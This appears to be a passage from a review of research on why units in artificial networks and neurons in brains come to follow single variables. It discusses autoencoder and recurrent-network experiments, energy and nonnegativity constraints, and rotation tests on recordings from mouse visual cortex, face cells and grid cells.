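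Whittington and colleagues also trained autoencoders, which have to reproduce their own input. A random matrix mixed the six sources into 50 measurements, and the network had to represent them with ten units. Random directions in 50 dimensions are nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of about 0.14. The simplest version had a linear encoder and no other hidden layers, so it was the closest match to the paper's Theorem 2. It differed only in passing its outputs through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, so the read-out was not strictly linear. The units aligned only when the network had all three penalties.

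A deeper autoencoder gave the same result on data from a random ReLU network, which mixed the sources nonlinearly. The theorems do not cover this case. Independence alone is provably not enough to recover sources from an arbitrary nonlinear mixture, so the success must depend on additional features of the data or the network. The experiment shows only that the three penalties help with this kind of mixture.

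### Variational autoencoders

A *variational autoencoder* represents each image by a mean and a spread for every unit. It adds random noise of that spread to each mean, then reconstructs the image from these noisy values. The training loss also penalizes codes that differ from a standard Gaussian distribution. This penalty includes the squared mean of each unit, so Whittington and colleagues did not add a separate activity penalty. They used a ReLU to keep the means nonnegative and penalized the squared weights in part of the decoder.

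They tested ten-unit models on two standard sets of computer-generated images, Shapes3D (six sources) and dSprites (five). To compare their results with earlier work, they used the *mutual information gap*. For each source, this score compares the two units that carry the most information about it, and it is high when one carries much more than the other. Duplicated units therefore lower the score, even in an aligned code.

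On both data sets, stronger weight penalties led to higher scores. The scores were generally higher than those of any β-VAE the team trained. A β-VAE is a common type of model that multiplies the Gaussian penalty by a constant β. On dSprites, the β-VAEs with high scores reconstructed the images poorly because they had stopped using some of their units.

Alignment in variational autoencoders is weaker evidence for the theory than the ablations. These models add noise to each unit separately, which already distinguishes the units' axes from other directions and may cause alignment without nonnegativity. Comparing β-VAEs with and without a ReLU on Shapes3D is more useful because both add noise in the same way. The ReLU improved the scores.

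### Cutting corners

All the sources so far were independent. In *Range, not Independence*, Dorrell and colleagues tested networks on dependent sources to see whether, as the linear theory predicts, removing extreme combinations of source values causes more mixing than removing combinations from the middle or making some combinations more common.

Correlated sources required a different score, because a unit that follows one of two correlated sources also carries information about the other. The new score measures how much information a unit carries about each source when all the other sources are known. As with the mutual information ratio, it is then calculated by taking the largest share for each unit, averaging over units and rescaling the result.

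The researchers trained three kinds of network:

| Task | Sources | Data | Units examined | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What-where | 2, with 9 values each | 81 images | 25 | ReLU, activity and weight penalties |
| Reproducing sources | 3, with 21 values each | up to 9,261 combinations | 6 | soft penalty on negative activity, activity and weight penalties |
| Isaac3D | 6 | 12,288 images | 12 | 10 allowed values per unit, weight decay |

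In the what-where task, the input is a grid of 81 pixels, divided into nine regions of nine, with one pixel on. The network must output which region the pixel is in ("where") and its position within that region ("what"). When every combination was equally common, each hidden unit followed only one of the two variables. Networks without the ReLU and the penalties had units that followed both.

This experiment is a stronger test of nonlinear codes than it may appear. Only one pixel is on at a time, so each unit has a separate incoming weight for each image. The hidden layer can therefore produce any nonnegative pattern of activity across the 81 images, including the rectified mixed codes that can use as little energy as aligned ones, yet its units still aligned with single variables.

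The researchers then changed the data in three ways:

- **Removing a corner.** Leaving out a single corner combination did not cause mixing, but leaving out more than that did.
- **Removing the diagonals.** They removed combinations along both diagonals, from the middle outward. Even when this included one combination at each of the four corners, the units did not become mixed.
- **Adding correlation.** They duplicated combinations along a diagonal, so every combination still occurred. This caused less mixing than removing a corner did at the same level of statistical dependence.

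The order of these effects agrees with the linear theory, but the amounts do not fully agree. Under the exact condition for linear codes, the best code stays unmixed when the six combinations nearest one corner are removed, but becomes mixed when the nearest ten are removed. The trained networks seem to have started mixing after fewer removals. Their hidden layer could be nonlinear, so the linear threshold doesn't have to apply.

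The network that reproduced three sources gave the same ranking, even though its decoder was also nonlinear. When the sources were independent, units aligned with single sources. Removing the corners of the data made units mix sources far more than adding correlation or removing central data did.

For Isaac3D, a set of realistic computer-generated images, Dorrell and colleagues used a quantised latent autoencoder, in which each unit can take only a few values. Removing corners was again the most harmful change. But the model did not require its units to be nonnegative and had no activity penalty, so larger offsets cannot explain why its units mixed variables.

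Dorrell and colleagues regard quantisation as analogous to their constraints because it also gives the units preferred axes and limits how much of the space the code can use. The results may be similar because a grid of allowed values represents a rectangle most efficiently when the rectangle's sides line up with the grid, but no theorem connects the two models. The Isaac3D result supports the claim that corners matter but doesn't test the energy explanation.

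### Recurrent networks

A *recurrent network* updates its activity at every time step, using its previous activity. Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks to produce two cosine waves with different frequencies. Each network had 16 units, and training included a soft penalty on negative activity as well as penalties on activity and weights.

The extreme combinations that occur depend on the ratio between the frequencies. If one frequency is twice the other, for example, the signals are cos t and cos 2t. When cos t is −1, cos 2t is always 1, so the two signals never reach −1 together. A unit that follows only cos t needs an offset of 1 and has a mean squared activity of 1.5. Adding 0.2 cos 2t reduces the offset to 0.8 and the mean squared activity to 1.16, so the mixed unit uses less energy than the pure one.

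If the ratio of the two frequencies is irrational, the signals eventually come arbitrarily close to every combination of values, so mixing them saves no energy. As expected, the trained networks mixed the signals when one frequency was double the other and separated them when the ratio was irrational. They also separated frequencies with other fractional ratios, a case the paper only partly proves. Recurrent ReLU networks followed the same pattern on a task that required combining two input frequencies.

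In a more complicated experiment, a *student* network learned to reproduce the output of a *teacher* network. The teacher was a random recurrent network with two hidden units, whose activities served as the sources. The student had 64 rectified linear units, and its training penalized activity and weights. The teacher's output was a rotated version of its two hidden activities, so the task did not directly reward the student for having units that each followed one source.

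The researchers controlled the sources by choosing the teacher's inputs at each time step. Most of the alignment remained when they added correlation but kept the corners, whereas units became mixed when they removed corners. Making the corners rarer also caused mixing, but more slowly. The exact theorems do not predict this last effect, but one would expect it from a network that can tolerate small errors.

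In simulations of navigation, Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks to report their position on a three-by-three grid and their displacement from a reward. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, and in others it was always in one of two places. As long as some rooms had randomly placed rewards, separate units represented the two variables, even though position and reward were correlated. When every room restricted the reward to one of two places, units mixed the two variables.

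An earlier model by Whittington and colleagues gave similar results for location and objects. When the model used a ReLU and the objects' positions changed between environments, separate groups of units represented location and objects. Without the ReLU, there was only one kind of unit. When the objects always stayed in the same places, the units that represented location also responded to objects.

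Dorrell and colleagues also simulated their example of an overlooked source. A network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated but range-independent, and each unit followed one object. When they left the third object out of the analysis, the units that followed it looked mixed, as expected.

### Why ReLU networks align

Most of these networks could have used rectified mixed codes, which use as little energy as aligned ones when incoming weights are not penalized, so something else must favor alignment in the networks that showed it.

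One possible explanation is that rectified pairs need extra incoming weights. For sources between −1 and 1, these weights give rectified pairs a higher total penalty than the aligned linear code once the ratio of the weight penalty to the activity penalty exceeds 2/9. For sources between 0 and 1, the threshold is 1/18, or about 0.056. The ratio was 0.1 in the deep ReLU networks that Whittington and colleagues trained, so the weight penalty may have been strong enough to give the aligned linear code the lower total.

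This calculation covers a single hidden layer and compares only two kinds of code, so a third kind might do better than either. It also doesn't obviously explain the network that reproduced three sources between 0 and 1, where the ratio was only 0.01. That network had additional layers before and after the units in question, so the threshold may not apply to it. Training ReLU networks with one hidden layer at ratios above and below the threshold would test the explanation directly. None of the experiments above did this, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

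A high alignment score also cannot show whether a ReLU network learned the linear code that the theorems describe or an aligned rectified code that they do not cover. Both units in a rectified pair may follow the same source, and the pair then scores as well as a linear unit.

In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell and colleagues show that training a sufficiently wide network with one hidden ReLU layer and suitable penalties can be written as a convex problem. The method they used for linear codes might therefore lead to a proof here too, but they have not yet derived a condition for when several sources align in such a network.

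Another possibility is that the activation function favors the units' axes because it acts on each unit separately. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) tested this with autoencoders trained on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, with no penalties on activity or weights. Bird applied tanh, an S-shaped function, along a rotated set of axes instead of the units' own, then measured how many of the network's responses fell within a narrow cone around each direction. Before training, the responses showed no clear preference. After training, they clustered around the rotated axes rather than the units' own.

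Bird changed the axes directly, so the experiment is good evidence that activation functions can influence a code's orientation even without nonnegativity or an energy cost. But a code can cluster around an axis without that axis following one source. Bird found a few directions that seemed to correspond to recognizable features, such as sky and water, but hand-picked them and interpreted them subjectively. In the what-where task, units without the ReLU and the penalties stayed mixed, so an activation function alone does not always produce alignment.

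The clearest experimental evidence that nonnegativity itself matters comes from networks with linear hidden layers. These layers have no activation function that could explain the results, and removing the soft penalty on negative activity was enough to leave their units responding to mixtures of variables.

Other activity penalties may have related effects. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) bases its penalty on Poisson noise, a common model of random spiking in which a neuron's variability grows with its firing rate. But its title refers to modular connections, and a network can have separate groups of connections without each unit following one source.

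The way networks learn can also favor mixed units, whether or not those units use less energy. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) analyses ReLU networks through equivalent networks whose units are linear but switch on and off depending on the context. It finds that units which serve several contexts speed up learning, so training tends to reuse them, and this tendency grows with the number of contexts and the depth of the network. The resulting units are mixed in a structured way that reflects the features of the task.

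## Evidence from recordings of neurons

Because researchers can't remove the energy cost from a brain and retrain it, as they do with artificial networks, they can instead record a population's responses, rotate them on a computer and compare the result with the original. The neurons' own axes are arbitrary if the rotated code is just as good, but not if the real code uses less activity or the same axes appear in other brains.

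### Rotating responses from mouse visual cortex

*Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) reports the most direct test of whether real axes save energy. The test used public recordings of about 20,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex of a mouse viewing striped patterns at different angles. The recordings measured calcium, which rises when a neuron fires, and software estimated the spikes from it. Bordelon and Pehlevan sorted the angles into 100 bins and averaged the roughly 45 responses in each bin to reduce noise.

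They were mainly interested in how a downstream neuron learns from a few examples. Under a simple learning rule, what it learns depends only on the dot products between the population's responses. It would therefore learn equally well from any rotation of the code, so learning performance can't explain why the mouse has this particular code. Bordelon and Pehlevan proposed that energy use might, and tested the idea in four steps:

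1. Subtract each neuron's spontaneous activity, which leaves the change that each stimulus causes.
2. Apply a random rotation to these changes.
3. Give each rotated unit the smallest offset that keeps it nonnegative for every stimulus.
4. Average the activity over units and stimuli, and compare it with the average for the real code.

The third step gives every rotated code the lowest activity possible for its orientation. A rotated unit's mean activity is then the difference between its average and lowest responses, which is the offset in the linear theory. The comparison therefore uses the sum of the offsets, not the sum of their squares.

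The real code had much lower activity than its random rotations, in groups of neurons of various sizes. Responses to photographs gave the same result, as did electrode recordings from the visual cortex of other mice. The result also held when the researchers did not normalize each neuron's activity, and when they excluded rotated codes with unrealistically high peaks.

However, the real code does not have the lowest possible activity. Bordelon and Pehlevan started from the real code and gradually adjusted the rotation to reduce activity, and they found a less active code with the same dot products. Their search could stop at a local optimum, so codes with even less activity may exist. Both the real code and the one they found were still much less active than the random rotations.

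Any population of selective neurons would have much less total activity than a random rotation of it, even if each neuron responded to a particular combination of variables. Suppose each of 100 neurons responds to a different one of 100 stimuli, with an activity of 1. The total activity is then 1 for every stimulus. A random rotation gives every new unit a small positive or negative share of all 100 responses, so each unit needs an offset of about 0.25 to keep its activity nonnegative, and the total activity rises to about 25. The mouse's neurons were more selective than the rotated units.

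The striped patterns also differed only in their angle, so every rotated unit depends on that one variable, as the real neurons do. The rotated codes are therefore as aligned as the original. The test shows that the actual tuning curves are economical, but not that separate neurons represent different variables. The photographs differ in many ways, but Bordelon and Pehlevan did not test which variables each neuron followed.

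The result is further complicated by noise, because the analysis treats responses as fixed, but real neurons respond differently each time. With Poisson noise, which grows with the firing rate, a larger offset makes the signal harder to read. The rotated codes would then be less informative as well as more active, and the mouse's code might have low activity because that makes it more reliable. Bordelon and Pehlevan show that with Gaussian noise, the rotated codes remain equally good for learning.

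### The same axes in different brains and networks

If axes were arbitrary, we would not expect two individuals to share them. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) introduces a test that pairs the units of one population with the most similar units of another, splitting a unit's match among several partners if the populations differ in size. The score is the average correlation between matched units. Khosla and Williams then gradually rotate one population. This preserves its dot products, so if the score falls, the original axes of the two populations must have been partly aligned.

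Khosla and Williams tried this on networks trained to recognize images. The score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. This happened whether the two networks differed in starting weights, architecture or training images.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the approach to several kinds of brain data. They found axes that were consistent across individuals, and between brains and artificial networks trained on the same sense. They also reported that these axes reduce the number of active neurons and the wiring needed downstream. These savings are consistent with the energy theory, but axes that arose for another reason could produce them too.

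De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared 12 language models with brain scans of people reading sentences. For each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, they found the model unit that correlated with it most strongly, then measured the correlation on new sentences. Randomly rotating the models' axes reduced the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. The correlation fell for all 12 models in both experiments, but the best rotation they could find gave a higher correlation than the models' own axes. They note that the axes of sensory cortex and image networks are much closer to the best possible match.

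The language result provides little evidence about single neurons, because each voxel combines the activity of many neurons and the researchers rotated the models, not the brain responses. More generally, shared axes don't have to align with single sources, since two brains could contain the same mixtures of sources. Researchers also need to know what the variables are to test whether neurons follow single variables.

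### Face cells

In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) used a β-VAE to find candidate variables. They trained the model on 2,100 unlabeled face photographs and compared its units with earlier recordings of 159 neurons in two macaques that had seen the same faces. The neurons were in a face patch, a region of visual cortex that responds especially to faces.

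The researchers predicted each neuron's firing from all the model's units, using a regression that favors a few large weights. A neuron scored highly if one unit had most of the weight. The average scores of 51 β-VAEs were about as high as those of small groups of real neurons used in place of the model. Every other type of model scored lower, including a hand-built model of faces and a network trained to recognize them. Across 400 β-VAEs, those that separated variables better also matched the neurons better, with a correlation of 0.96.

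The β-VAE could also reconstruct new faces from very few neurons. Higgins and colleagues left 62 faces out of its training, then used 12 neurons to set the values of 12 model units. The resulting pictures were better than those from an ordinary autoencoder with 30 neurons and comparable to those from a standard variational autoencoder with 27.

These results are good evidence that some face cells mainly follow one of the model's variables, but they don't show that most do. In only about 10% of the neurons, a single unit explained more than half as much of the response as all 50 units of the hand-built model together. Some of the variables were also unclear. When 300 people chose labels for 11 of the units, an average of 32% picked the most popular label for a unit (range 11% to 70%), compared with 12% expected by chance.

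Higgins and colleagues also replaced the neurons with random weighted averages of their responses, and the scores dropped sharply. This resembles a rotation test, but all the weights were positive. Such averages tend to resemble each other, and they do not preserve the dot products between responses. The lower scores could therefore reflect a change in the population's geometry as well as in its axes. A rotation would have been a better control because it changes only the axes.

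Faces may also be a special case. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes neurons in V4, an intermediate visual area, whose responses vary gradually along an axis between their most and least activating images. These axes can combine color, texture, curvature and object structure. It is still an open question whether the axes break down into a smaller set of variables that many neurons share.

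*Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network* (Soulos and Isik, 2024) found that similar models predicted human brain scans well and that people could interpret most of the models' variables. Like the language study, it used voxels, so it cannot show what individual neurons follow.

### Grid cells and rewards

Grid cells in the entorhinal cortex fire at places that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Two experiments seemed to disagree about how rewards affect them. As Dorrell and colleagues describe the results, Butler and colleagues (2019) found that rewards rotated the lattice but the cells still coded only position, while Boccara and colleagues (2019) found that the lattice warped toward rewards, so the cells mixed reward with position. Butler's animals alternated between searching for randomly placed rewards and visiting specific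 rewarded places, whereas Boccara's group kept the possible reward sites fixed for a day. Whittington and colleagues had already suggested that this difference mattered, but their theory required reward and position to be independent, which they weren't in either experiment. Dorrell and colleagues point out that Butler's design still allowed every combination of reward and position, which makes the two range-independent, while Boccara's made some combinations impossible. The linear theory therefore predicts separate codes in Butler's experiment and allows mixed ones in Boccara's. This fits both results, but Dorrell and colleagues proposed it after the fact, and the experiments may have differed in other ways that matter. A stronger test would vary only which combinations are possible, within one experiment.

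### Neurons that only look mixed

A neuron that follows a single variable can appear to mix several if the analysis leaves that variable out and includes others correlated with it. Suppose three variables each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. A neuron follows only the third, but the experimenter has measured only the first two. A linear regression of the neuron's activity on those two will give each a weight of 1/3, and together they will explain a third of the variance in its activity.

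This happened in Dorrell and colleagues' three-object simulation, where they correlated the objects' positions by clustering them along a line in half of the rooms.

The same artefact could occur in real recordings, though the simulation doesn't show how common it is. Hardcastle and colleagues (2017) reported entorhinal neurons with mixed tuning to position, head direction and speed, and Dorrell and colleagues suggest that some of these might follow a single unmeasured variable. But they think many are truly mixed, such as cells that respond to both position and velocity, which appear to help update an animal's estimate of where it is.

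The opposite mistake is possible too: a neuron can look pure because the experiment changed only one of the variables it responds to.

### Why alignment does not identify its cause

Even if a neuron follows one variable, the reason may be that certain axes make a task easier to solve, not that they save energy. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 image-recognition networks to either maximize or minimize the soft matching score, which measures similarity, between one layer and the same layer of a reference network. For every layer they tested, the networks trained to be similar classified images more accurately. They argue that activation functions make some axes more useful than others. However, the score depends on a population's geometry as well as its axes, so minimizing it may also have damaged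 the information in the layer.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the constraints of hard tasks force different systems toward the same axes. If so, brains and networks could share axes without the same energy costs.

Results from models that don't require nonnegative values are a further reason for caution. De Varda and colleagues studied the residual stream of language models, the set of values that each layer reads and updates. No activation function directly keeps these values nonnegative, yet their axes matched those of other models better than random rotations did. This advantage was close to zero before training and grew during training. De Varda and colleagues suggest that it may come from Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the update of each weight separately. The β-VAE that matched the face cells did not require nonnegative units either.

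It is also unclear how closely real neurons minimise their offsets. Whittington and Dorrell note that baseline firing may protect a neuron by preventing ions from building up, though it uses extra energy. A neuron might then keep firing above the minimum its signal requires. They describe their broader thesis, that a few biological constraints explain much of what single neurons do, as "a long way from substantiated".

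Researchers can test the constraints separately in models and compare the results with recordings. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* does this for MSTd, a region of monkey cortex that responds to the motion an animal sees as it moves. Real neurons there tend to have one preferred direction of rotation, as did most units in networks with a nonnegativity constraint and in a model that used nonnegative matrix factorisation. Networks without the constraint often had units with several preferred directions, even when training included an L1 penalty, which pushes values toward zero. This supports a role for nonnegativity, but a neuron with one preferred direction may still combine several sources, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of the energy cost.

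Finding that neurons mix variables when extreme combinations are missing would not show that the energy cost is responsible either, because the quantised autoencoder also mixed variables under that condition, without an activity penalty. An experiment to test the energy cost would have to change how much energy a given amount of neural activity uses, keep the task and stimuli the same, and measure whether the neurons' tuning changes.
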